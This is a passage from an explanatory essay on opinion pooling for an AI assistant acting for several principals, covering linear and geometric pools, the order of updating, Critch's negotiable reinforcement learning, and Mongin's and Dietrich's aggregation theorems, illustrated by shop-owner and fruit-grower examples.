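Stewart and Ojea Quintana's own solution is the set of all weighted averages, which gives the same result whether the group pools or conditions first. They show that pooling into this set also commutes with two other kinds of update:

- imaging, if everyone moves probability between states in the same way;
- Jeffrey conditioning, if everyone changes their odds by the same factors.

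Averaging doesn't in general commute with Jeffrey conditioning if the evidence requires everyone to adopt the same new probabilities. Updating the average can shift its weights one way inside an event and another way inside its complement, so the result may not be an average of the members' new credences with any single set of weights.

Nobody can change the set by choosing when to pool, at least for updates that commute with it. But this holds only if the set includes the averages for every weight, even those that ignore one of the owners. Suppose the shop thinks it unfair to give either owner less than a quarter of the weight. After the scan, the remaining averages give "on time" a probability between 0.456 and 0.697 if the assistant pools first, and between 0.381 and 0.643 if it updates first. A set that is unaffected by timing therefore has to cover the full range of the owners' disagreement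 and can't be narrowed to a compromise between them.

The assistant still has to act, and the timing of its decision can matter even though the timing of the pooling doesn't. Suppose it judges each action by its lowest expected value over the whole set. Another shipment will pass through either a northern or a southern port, and both owners think each port is equally likely. Owner 1 gives the shipment a 0.9 chance of being on time if it goes through the north and 0.3 if it goes through the south. Owner 2 gives it 0.3 through the north and 0.9 through the south.

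Before anyone knows the route, both owners assign "on time" a probability of 0.6, so every average of their probabilities is also 0.6. With the original stakes, a promise is worth £1 and the assistant makes it. Once the carrier names the port, the set of probabilities runs from 0.3 to 0.9, whichever port it is. At 0.3 the promise is worth −£5, so the assistant declines. Stewart and Ojea Quintana mention that this widening, called *dilation*, can occur when sets of credences are updated on new evidence.

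A customer who wanted a promise would therefore ask before the carrier named the port, and a rival who wanted to prevent one would wait until afterward. The equal-weight linear pool would stay at 0.6 both before and after. Other decision rules for sets are less cautious, but if a rule lets the assistant choose freely whenever the averages disagree, the assistant's own preference determines the choice.

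### Averaging for the sake of accuracy

Pettigrew defends linear pooling by asking how accurate the members expect the group's credences to be. One measure of inaccuracy is the quadratic score, which adds up the squared differences between the credence in each state and its truth value, 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. This score is *strictly proper*, which means that everyone expects their own credences to score better than any others. Pettigrew's argument works for any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up inaccuracies across states.

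The argument rests on the premise that a group's credence function can't be one that every member expects to be less accurate than some particular alternative. Pettigrew then proves two things:

- If the group's credences are not a linear pool, some linear pool exists that every member expects to be more accurate.
- If they are a linear pool, no alternative exists that every member expects to be at least as accurate.

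On Monday, each owner expects their own credences to score 0.540, the equal-weight geometric pool 0.675, and the equal-weight linear pool 0.665, where lower is better. The owners disagree about the shipment, but both would rather the assistant used the linear pool. The difference between the pools is only 0.01, though, which is a small loss if order-invariance has real advantages.

The premise is the Pareto condition again, with credence functions in place of actions and accuracy in place of money. Someone who rejects Pareto because the experts' disagreement makes the whole panel look unreliable can reject this premise for the same reason. An argument from this premise does have an advantage over an earlier one by the philosopher Sarah Moss, who chose the credences that minimise a weighted average of the members' expected inaccuracies. Pettigrew objects that Moss's argument assumes averaging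 is the right way to merge numerical judgments.

If inaccuracy is measured by a logarithmic score, the linear pool minimises how much worse the members, on average, expect the group's credences to do than their own, whereas the geometric pool minimises how much worse the group expects its members' credences to do, on average, than the group's. For an assistant that answers to its principals, the members' view of the group seems more important than the group's view of its members.

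Pettigrew's theorem requires some weighted average at each time but doesn't fix the weights, so they can shift as they do when the assistant updates a linear pool. If they do, nobody can change the result by rescheduling shared evidence once the group has taken its first average. Someone can still influence the result by choosing when to take that average.

Pettigrew's premise helps the owners make that choice if they compare the two procedures on Monday, before anyone knows whether the scan will be favourable. The table shows how much worse, on average, each owner expects the assistant's score after the scan to be than their own.

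| | Pool-first | Update-first |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 0.089 | 0.101 |
| Owner 2 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Both owners expect pooling first to be more accurate, partly because each expects the scan to prove them right. If they pool first, each expects their own weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.545. Any member of a linear pool expects their weight to rise if their credences about the coming evidence differ from the pool's.

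By Tuesday, after a favourable scan, the owners no longer agree. Owner 1 still prefers the pool-first answer of 0.596, but owner 2 now expects the update-first answer of 0.512 to be more accurate. Both answers are linear pools of the owners' current credences, so the accuracy argument can't be used to choose between them.

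## What if the principals also want different things?

The shop's owners have mostly agreed about what a kept or broken promise is worth. But people who disagree about the facts often disagree about goals too, and then pooling their probabilities solves only part of the problem. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch considers two people who buy or build a machine to act for both. Before it starts, they agree on its policy, a complete plan of what it will do after anything it might observe. Critch and Stuart Russell develop the same idea in *Servant of Many Masters*.

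In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. So both prefer this bet on the colour to sharing the cake.

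A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy gives one principal more without giving another less. Critch uses each principal's own beliefs and utilities to measure what that principal gets, so always sharing the cake is not Pareto optimal. He also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer change their own in response.

### Rewarding the better forecaster

Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for what the two principals expect from a policy π. The machine can choose between two policies at random before it starts, which gives each principal a weighted average of what they expect from the two. The achievable pairs (V₁, V₂) therefore form a convex shape, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable pairs is achievable too. The Pareto-optimal pairs lie on its outer edge. For each of them there are non-negative weights, summing to one, for which no policy does better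 on

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π).

Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive.

The next step is to split the sum by what the machine might observe. Let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that principal i gave in advance to observation o, and let Vᵢ(a | o) be what i expects from action a after updating on o. If the machine observes once and then acts, the sum becomes

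sum over all o of [w₁P₁(o)V₁(a | o) + w₂P₂(o)V₂(a | o)].

The machine can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximises the total by maximising each bracket separately. Critch proves the same result for many steps by working backwards from the last step. In that case, P(o) is the probability of everything the machine has observed so far, given its own actions.

The machine must therefore judge an action's value to each principal using that principal's own updated beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the machine has observed. Updating a linear pool changes the weights in the same way, but here a principal who forecasts well gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its beliefs.

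If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights never change, which gives the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can fail. A robot that gives Alice a fixed weight between 1/3 and 2/3 always shares the cake. With any other fixed weight, one of the two can't expect more than 20. If the weights start equal and change as Critch describes, a red cake moves Alice's weight to 0.9 and the other person's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then produces a weighted sum of 27, compared with 20 for sharing it.

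Suppose owner 2 of the shop counts a broken promise as a loss of £13 instead of £11. After the favourable scan, promising delivery is worth £4.48 to owner 1 and −£7.50 to owner 2, based on each owner's own beliefs. With equal fixed weights, the average is −£1.51, so the assistant declines. If the weights are instead updated on the scan, they become 0.66 and 0.34, because owner 1 had given that result a probability of 0.62 and owner 2 only 0.32. The weighted value is then £0.40, so the assistant makes the promise.

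### What a shared goal implies about timing

If both principals have the same utility function, the weighted sum is the expected utility under w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, the linear pool of their priors. Choosing the best action after each observation then amounts to updating that pool by Bayes' rule. So principals who share a goal and agree on a Pareto-optimal policy in advance pool their priors linearly before learning. For the shop, with equal weights, this gives the pool-first answer of 0.596.

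An assistant that updates first and then averages equally acts as if its starting weights depended on what it later saw. It acts as if owner 1's starting weight were 0.34 after a favourable scan and 0.64 after an unfavourable one. No single agreement on Monday could include both weights. One decision won't show the problem, because some set of starting weights justifies it, but a series of decisions can. For example, the assistant that reserved a courier for 20 pence and then never promised delivery chose a plan that both owners expected to be worse than doing nothing.

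Geometric pooling can also lead to plans that everybody expects to be worse, as in the example where it led to paying £35 for a ticket that both owners valued at £30. The case for pooling first is therefore a case for averaging first, but it doesn't determine the weights or the date of the agreement.

### Keeping to the deal

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small program that follows this rule. It moves a simulated agent across a grid called FrozenLake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach a square marked 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach a square marked 2 and believes each move has a 0.2 chance of failing and sending the agent to a different neighbouring square. The program found its policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample belief states.

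In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had been certain that all eight would succeed, while principal 2 had given this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in principal 1's favour. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

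Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point on the two routes, by running 100 simulations from that point in the world the loser believed in. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's collapsed after the first failed move. These runs show that the program behaves as the theorem predicts, but they can't show whether real people would keep to the agreement once they saw themselves losing.

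A principal who predicts badly can regain influence by predicting better later, unless their weight has reached zero. Lost influence can still outlast the disagreement that caused it. After many favourable scans, the shop owners agree about the shipment, but their weights stay close to six to one. If Monday's agreement covers all the shop's business, owner 2's wishes will count for about a sixth as much as owner 1's in decisions about opening hours or staff.

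Owner 2 might well want to renegotiate. But as long as both weights are positive, the existing policy is still Pareto optimal by the owners' current beliefs, so no new deal would be better for both of them. For example, Bob would like half of a red cake, but Alice has no reason to give it to him. *Servant of Many Masters* says that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contracts after the bets are settled.

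Pareto optimality isn't enough to make a deal acceptable. As Critch notes, a policy that serves only one player can be Pareto optimal, so the players have to find weights that leave each of them better off than under their best alternative. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the 2018 paper, doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome.

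### Lying about beliefs

The same reviewer pointed out that principals may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely. Another thought that rewarding accurate models would remove the incentive to cheat, but the cake example shows that it doesn't. Suppose Alice tells the robot that red and green are equally likely, while Bob is honest. If the cake is red, Alice still gets all of it. If it is green, the weights are now 0.36 for Alice and 0.64 for Bob, which is close enough for the robot to share the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 if she lies, compared with 27 if she is honest.

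The table shows what each expects, by their real beliefs, if the robot starts with equal weights.

| | Bob is honest | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice says 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice does better by saying 50% than by being honest, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both lie, the robot always shares the cake, and they lose the bet they both wanted. A principal rewarded for accuracy wants to look right when they win, but also to limit their losses when they are wrong. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

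He also points out that Alice may know that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She would then want to learn from him, perhaps by trading some of her weight for the information. Until they make such trades, the robot could be settling a bet that one of them wouldn't have made if they had seen the other's evidence.

### Merging beliefs and goals separately

It might seem simpler to give the robot one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, each a compromise between Alice's and Bob's. But such a robot often can't respect what they both want. Let p be its credence that the cake is red, and let a and b be the utilities it gives to Alice and Bob getting the whole cake. Both people prefer their bet to the reverse bet, which gives a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice, and from which each expects only 3. For the robot to agree, it needs

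pa + (1 − p)b > pb + (1 − p)a, or equivalently (2p − 1)(a − b) > 0.

The robot must therefore either think red is more likely and prefer to give Alice the cake, or think green is more likely and prefer to give it to Bob. It can't be neutral about the colour or about who gets the cake, and it can't side with Alice on one and Bob on the other.

In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an impossibility theorem for groups in general. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any probabilities all its members share and makes Pareto-optimal decisions. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must always be those of the same member.

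Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 that does not assume separate merging, and he summarises it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015). Suppose that each member maximises expected utility, that an observer acting for the group does too, and that the members differ enough in both beliefs and values. If the observer must follow every unanimous strict preference, then the observer's probabilities or utilities must be those of one member. If the observer must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with any member who has a strict preference when no other member has the opposite preference, then no preferences the observer could have would meet these conditions.

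Critch's robot avoids these results because it doesn't assign one fixed utility to each outcome. It values Alice getting the cake more if the cake is red, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. Formally, it behaves as if a hidden coin flip had made either Alice or Bob right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. A red cake is then evidence for Alice's values as well as her beliefs. Critch calls the coin a fiction and concedes that many people would think it a mistake to mix facts and values this way.

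### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin himself questions whether such agreement deserves respect. He imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others want to preserve it and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everybody wants the bridge, but the two groups disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that an observer should base a decision on reasons taken from the members' own. Here those reasons conflict, so the shared preference gives the observer no reason either to build the bridge or to reject it.

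The bet on the cake is open to the same objection. Alice and Bob like the bet only because each expects to win at the other's expense. Whatever the true probability of red, sharing the cake produces a total of 40 and the bet only 30. If that probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, both of them get less on average from the bet than the 20 they would each get from sharing. At 1/2, for example, each gets 15.

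The objection is weaker if Alice and Bob have signed the agreement. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and thinks that unanimous decisions get their authority from a different principle, democratic sovereignty. He says spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that principle too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. A robot that carries out a bet its owners chose is therefore easier to defend than one that infers that they would both like to bet and bets for them.

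In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a compromise that requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only between acts whose results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. This requirement doesn't cover the bet on the cake, because Alice and Bob disagree about the colour. Under this requirement, the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a linear pool of theirs.

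Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons too. Everybody might think that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they believe the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. Mongin gives an example in which following such agreement is clearly a mistake. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, then put it back, and each sees only their own draw. Somebody who has drawn a white ball gives a probability of only 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both people report 0.1, a listener who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white and that the total is therefore certainly even.

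A linear pool would leave the probability at 0.1. A geometric pool of their credences in the four possible pairs of draws would give the right answer, because each person has ruled out the pairs in which their own ball was black. Baccelli and Stewart recommend geometric pooling in this setting of private events.

### How Dietrich arrives at the geometric pool

Dietrich asks when a group with different beliefs and values can behave like one rational agent, both at any given time and as it learns. The members' current preferences determine the group's, and all of them maximise expected utility. Dietrich adds three conditions:

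- **Dynamic Rationality:** when everybody learns the same event, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto:** if all the members have exactly the same probabilities and are indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

When there are at least three states and individual utilities are fixed, the only rules that meet these conditions combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a geometric pool whose weights sum to one. Dynamic Rationality is order-invariance applied to preferences, so Yang's doubts about order-invariance apply to it too.

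Dietrich illustrates the difference with an example from Gilboa and colleagues, in which two gentlemen may fight a duel. Gentleman 1 assigns probability 0.85 to himself being stronger, 0.05 to gentleman 2 being stronger, and 0.10 to gentleman 2 having a better weapon. Gentleman 2 assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70 to the same three possibilities. Gentleman 1 values winning at 1 and losing at −5, gentleman 2 values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and both value not fighting at 0. Each expects to gain from the duel, before and after they learn that gentleman 2 has no better weapon. The table shows the duel's value to the group when the two men get equal weight in both beliefs and utilities.

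| | Before the news | After the news, updating the earlier pool | After the news, pooling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two gentlemen agree to the duel only because each expects to win. Before the news, the group would reject the duel under either linear or geometric pooling. After the news, a group using linear pooling would accept the duel if it updates its earlier pooled belief, but reject it if it averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs. Under geometric pooling, both methods lead to the same decision.

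Dietrich's groups also give each member separate weights for beliefs and goals. The two weights can differ, and neither changes when evidence arrives. In the shop, averaging the owners' utilities would put the cost of a broken promise at £12, halfway between £11 and £13, so the assistant would need a credence above 12/21, or 0.571, to make the promise. The geometric pool gives 0.537 after the scan, so the assistant declines. Under Critch's rule it made the promise, because owner 1's better prediction gave owner 1's beliefs more weight. The rule also gave owner 1's goals more weight, but the assistant would have made the promise without that change, since the updated linear pool gives 0.596, above the 0.571 needed when the owners' utilities count equally.

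### The premise that separates the two conclusions

Critch and Dietrich both want a group that updates consistently, but they differ on whether the group must respect a preference that its members share while disagreeing about the probabilities. Critch requires this, so when the members have the same goals, the group's starting belief must be a linear pool. Dietrich requires the group to respect a shared preference only when the members all assign the same probabilities, which allows the geometric pool.

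| | When the group must follow a shared preference | What the group must do when it learns | Resulting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, with a shared goal | Always, by the members' beliefs at the time of the agreement | Carry out the agreed policy | A linear pool, formed once and then updated |
| Gilboa and colleagues | When the results depend only on events with agreed probabilities | No requirement | A linear pool |
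| Dietrich | When the members agree on every probability | Get the same result by updating its old preferences as by merging the members' new ones | A geometric pool |

Dietrich's weaker premise permits geometric pooling but doesn't require it. A group that averaged its members' priors once and then only updated the average would also satisfy Minimal Pareto and never contradict its earlier plans. Dietrich excludes such a group by assuming that the members' current preferences determine the group's, so the group can't keep track of how much weight each member should now get. A group that satisfied this assumption and also respected every shared preference would have to follow one person's beliefs. Dietrich conjectures that even the weaker condition of Gilboa and colleagues would have the same result.

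*Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022) shows how much depends on this premise by restricting unanimity differently. It requires a planner to follow only those shared preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn. The planner must still add up people's utilities, but the planner's beliefs need only meet a weak compatibility condition with theirs and can otherwise be unrelated. Bets on unsettled questions tie a group's beliefs to the linear pool, and nobody still wants to bet on a question once the evidence has settled it.

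Anyone who considers Alice and Bob's bet a legitimate deal therefore has a reason to average beliefs before learning. A critic can reject that reason by arguing that the bet is a mistake, even though both of them welcome it, but would still need another argument for the geometric pool.

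## What should an assistant acting on group beliefs do?

Designers of AI systems already choose pooling rules, mostly to merge the answers of several language models rather than the beliefs of several people. In Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *From Debate to Decision*, three models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option. From the second round on, it first reads a summary of the others' previous answers. After each round, the system takes a new equal-weight linear pool of the models' probabilities, so pooling comes after the evidence. Wang and colleagues prefer averaging to voting because a vote counts a model that gives an option 0.6 the same as one that gives it 0.99. They keep the weights equal because learning better ones would require extra data.

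The system uses the pool to decide whether to answer. It uses questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the right option's pooled probability reaches about 95% of the time. If exactly one option reaches the cutoff on a new question, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it passes the question to a human. The models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer in 586 debates, and this check flagged 81.9% of them. Simple thresholds on the pooled probabilities did about as well. The 95% guarantee requires only that new questions resemble the old ones, so it would also hold for a geometric pool and isn't a reason to prefer a linear one.

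*LLM-Prior* pools geometrically and in the other order, merging the agents' priors before the shared data arrive. Besides order-invariance, it cites the advantage that log-concave priors, a well-behaved kind with a single peak, have a geometric pool that is also log-concave, which makes some sampling methods easier. But each agent writes its prior from a private context, so the priors already contain some evidence before they are pooled. With weights that sum to one, the pool gives that evidence only its agent's weight, as happened with the scan that only owner 1 had seen.

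A third use of pooling is to model a single network. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a language model as a group of "subagents", each with its own probabilities for what comes next. They use the geometric pool because training rewards log-probabilities, and because a network's last layer adds weighted log-probabilities and rescales them, which is geometric pooling. They also prove that if each subagent values an outcome by the log of the probability it assigned to that outcome, a linear pool can never make some subagents better off without making others worse off. A geometric pool can benefit them all when there are three or more outcomes.

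Each subagent in that model has already updated on the text so far, so learning again comes before pooling. Because that text is an event, geometric pooling over a fixed list of complete continuations gives the same result in either order. Pooling one word at a time can still give different probabilities from pooling whole continuations, because the two methods pool over different lists of states.

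None of these papers compares pooling before learning with pooling after learning for an assistant with several human principals. The closest evidence comes from simulations of the losses caused by a badly chosen rule and from an audit of what happens when sources make the same mistakes.

### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated cases where two sources report probabilities for a yes/no question and the correct combined probability is known. They scored each pooling rule by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The table shows how many bits per question each rule lost compared with the correct probability.

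| How the two reports arise | Average | Geometric, equal weights | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report is right for one of two readings of the question, and nobody knows which reading applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Each source has its own independent evidence, and both started at 1/2 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Each source has its own independent evidence but doubles its log-odds through overconfidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

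A difference of one bit corresponds to a factor of two in a bettor's wealth. Someone who bet on the average in the second situation would have about half as much money after ten rounds as someone who bet on the correct probabilities, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred rounds.

Counting right and wrong decisions at a threshold of 1/2 does not reveal these losses. For two reports, all three rules exceed 1/2 exactly when the reports add up to more than one. Reports of 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, which all mean "yes". At other thresholds, the rules can lead to different decisions. When a human review cost a fifth of the loss it would prevent, averaging independent reports led to an expense of 0.182 per case, against a minimum of 0.165. With three people, the rules can disagree even at 1/2. Reports of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25 average 0.497, but their equal-weight geometric pool is 0.690.

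Tammet and colleagues also varied how much evidence the sources shared. When each source had one shared observation and one of its own, the best common weight on the log-odds was 0.6, between the geometric pool's 1/2 and the multiplicative pool's 1. Even with that weight, the pool lost 0.044 bits per question. No fixed weight can correct for partial overlap, because the right correction depends on what the observations were.

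The simulations assume that somebody knows how the reports came about. They pool finished reports, so they don't compare pooling before and after learning. They are also a better guide to merging evidence than to merging priors, because none of the three situations involves two people who simply started with different opinions.

### Mistakes that every source shares

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (November 2026), Zou and Liu audited language models as sources of priors. They asked two models from different vendors to guess the coefficients of small regressions, such as how much each feature of a house adds to its price. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and the two models. Averaging twenty answers was no more accurate than using one.

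A multiplicative pool treats such answers as independent evidence. Zou and Liu prove that if the answers share a bias, the pool converges on the wrong value while its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking, so the probability that its interval contains the truth tends to zero. Suppose each of twenty answers is too high by about 0.5 and has a stated standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying them gives a pool that is still about 0.5 too high but has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so the truth is more than four standard deviations away. With weights of 1/20 each, the standard deviation would stay at 0.5. *LLM-Prior* uses weights that sum to one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but no choice of weights removes an error that every source makes.

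Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each feature's relationship to the outcome by itself, when the question was about its effect with the other features held fixed. Correcting for this lowered the correlations between models to between 0.09 and 0.78, but they stayed at 0.96 or more on a test with randomly chosen coefficients.

An assistant shouldn't count twenty opinions from one model as twenty independent opinions. It should also find out whether its principals have all consulted the same chatbot, because their reports may then share the chatbot's mistakes even if the principals have never spoken to each other.

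### A working procedure

The safest course is to keep opinions separate from evidence, because no rule that uses only credences can determine how many times a piece of evidence has been counted in them. The table gives a procedure based on this separation and the kind of support each step has.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Before evidence arrives, fix the list of states, the weights, the rule and the date of the first pool | Theorems show that these choices can change the answer. Making them is a judgement |
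| Record each principal's prior, and record each piece of evidence separately with its likelihood | Theorem: identical credences can call for different group credences |
| Note who has seen each piece and whether any pieces overlap | Theorems for evidence that everyone or only one person has seen; simulations for partial overlap |
| Match the rule to the evidence | Theorems for which rule is exact; simulations for the cost of a mismatch |
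| Compute the result in both orders | Theorems say when they must agree, so an unexpected gap reveals a broken assumption |
| Tell the principals if the order changes the action | Judgement |

The pooling rule is easier to choose if the assistant receives the evidence itself, because it then needs a rule only for the priors. It can apply each piece of evidence once to the pooled prior. A geometric pool with weights that sum to one suits principals who want the same answer whether they pool before or after updating on shared evidence. If they instead want the pool to keep any probability they all assign to an event, a linear pool, formed once and then updated, is a better fit.

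If the assistant receives only updated credences, its pooling rule also has to account for the evidence behind them. In *Combining Opinion Pooling and Evidential Updating for Multi-Agent Consensus*, Lee, Lawry and Winfield (2018) simulated 100 agents who occasionally received evidence and pooled in small groups. For some range of weights, the population settled on the truth faster than without pooling. But the right weights for a particular decision depend on what evidence each principal has seen.

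The principals should also agree on whether their weights apply to beliefs, goals, or both. Principals who let their weights shift with the evidence may accept a good forecaster gaining influence over the group's beliefs, but not over its goals.

### Three growers and a frost warning

Suppose three fruit growers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, share an AI assistant that must decide by 10 p.m. whether to hire heaters for their orchards. The heaters cost £4,000 and would save £8,000 worth of fruit in a hard frost but nothing otherwise, so they are worth hiring if the probability of a hard frost is above 0.5.

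At noon the growers agree on three states: no frost, a light frost and a hard frost. A light frost does no damage, but they list it separately because a frost warning is more likely before a light frost than when no frost is coming. They choose the geometric pool with equal weights, and each gives the assistant their credences.

At six, the weather service publishes a frost warning that all three read. They agree that the probability of such a warning is 0.2 if there will be no frost, 0.4 if there will be a light frost and 0.6 if there will be a hard frost. At eight, Ana reads a thermometer in her valley and tells only the assistant the result. The reading is twice as probable before a hard frost as before a light frost or no frost. The assistant records the warning as public, with relative likelihoods (1, 2, 3), and the reading as private to Ana, with relative likelihoods (1, 1, 2).

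| | Noon: none, light, hard | Hard frost, given the warning | Hard frost, given both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.522 |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.789 |
| Cleo | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.353 |
| Geometric pool | 0.463, 0.295, 0.242 | 0.408 | 0.580 |

Before using both reports, the assistant has to check whether they overlap. If the weather service had already used Ana's thermometer to write its warning, her reading would add nothing, so the probability would stay at 0.408 and the growers would be better off without heaters. Suppose Ana confirms that the service has no access to her thermometer, and that the two reports are independent given tonight's weather.

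The assistant now works out the probability of a hard frost in both orders. The table also shows the linear pool's results for comparison.

| How the assistant reaches its answer | Geometric | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| It pools the noon credences and applies each report once | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| It pools the growers' current credences, when only Ana knows the reading | 0.465 | 0.463 |
| It pools the growers' current credences after Ana has shared the reading | 0.580 | 0.555 |

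With the geometric pool, whether the growers get heaters depends on the order of pooling and updating. Hiring heaters gains about £640 on average if the assistant applies both reports to the noon pool, but loses about £280 if it pools the current credences. The growers chose a rule that should give the same answer in either order when they share all the evidence, so the gap shows that they don't. The assistant should tell them that the two orders give different answers because of Ana's reading, and that pooling the current credences gives the reading only a third of its force. Once Ben and Cleo have seen the reading and accepted its likelihood, both orders give 0.580 and the assistant hires the heaters.

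Ana might not want to share the reading. The assistant could still update the pool on it, but it couldn't publish the group's full credences from both before and after the update, because anyone could divide one set by the other and recover the likelihood. The assistant would also be spending Ben's and Cleo's money on evidence they can't check, so the growers should decide at noon whether to allow that.

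With a linear pool, pooling first and updating first can lead to different actions even after everyone has shared all their evidence. Suppose the heaters cost £4,800, which raises the threshold for hiring them to 0.6. Pooling first gives 0.615, which favours hiring, while updating first gives 0.555, which does not. The results differ because pooling first raises Ben's weight from 0.33 to 0.49, since he had thought these reports more probable than the others had. The assistant should follow the order that the growers fixed at noon. If they chose the order only after seeing tonight's two answers, Ben would favour one and Cleo the other. The assistant should also tell them that the other order would have led to a different action, so that they can discuss whether good forecasting should earn extra weight next time.

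### If only current credences are available

If the growers hired an assistant at nine, it would not have their noon credences or a record of the evidence. It would receive their current credences in all three states, including 0.522, 0.652 and 0.214 for a hard frost. The geometric pool would then give a hard frost a credence of 0.465.

That figure fits two situations. In one, Ben and Cleo haven't heard about Ana's reading, and the pool gives it too little force. In the other, they have heard about it but think her thermometer is useless, so only Ana has changed her credence. The growers then disagree about the likelihood, and an equal-weight geometric pool should give the reading one third of its force. The credences are the same in both cases, so the assistant has to ask what each grower has seen.

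Worst-case results give an estimate of how much this question matters. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) considers two experts who report probabilities for a yes/no outcome to an aggregator who doesn't know their prior or how they got their information. It measures how much the aggregator's expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows both these things and has seen both experts' evidence. If the experts' signals are independent given the underlying state, a rule that adds weighted log-odds keeps the excess to at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. If one expert knows everything the other knows, the best guarantee is about 0.0225. But if the signals may depend on each other in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which the aggregator can get by ignoring both experts and always answering 1/2.

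Knowing how the evidence overlaps therefore improves the guarantee about tenfold, while refining the formula for independent signals can gain at most 0.002. These numbers don't apply directly to the growers, who start from different priors, but the assistant should probably still use its last few minutes to ask who has seen what. If there is no time to ask, it can compute the answer under each plausible account of who has seen what, and act if all the answers fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, before it spends the growers' money, it should tell them that its decision would rest on a guess about the evidence.

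### When somebody reports zero

Suppose Cleo had said at noon that a hard frost was impossible, giving credences of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The geometric pool would treat her zero as a veto. If she has evidence that rules this frost out, it belongs in the record with the other evidence, where Ana and Ben can check it. If she only means "very unlikely", the assistant needs a nonzero probability from her.

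The assistant shouldn't make up a number to replace Cleo's zero. If Cleo moves 0.05 from "no frost" to "hard frost", the pool after both reports is 0.512 and the assistant hires the heaters. If she moves only 0.01, the pool is 0.379 and it doesn't. A programmer who replaced zeros with some small default would therefore be making the growers' decision for them. The linear pool is much less sensitive. If it is formed at noon and then updated, it gives 0.571 when Cleo says zero and 0.592 when she says 0.05.

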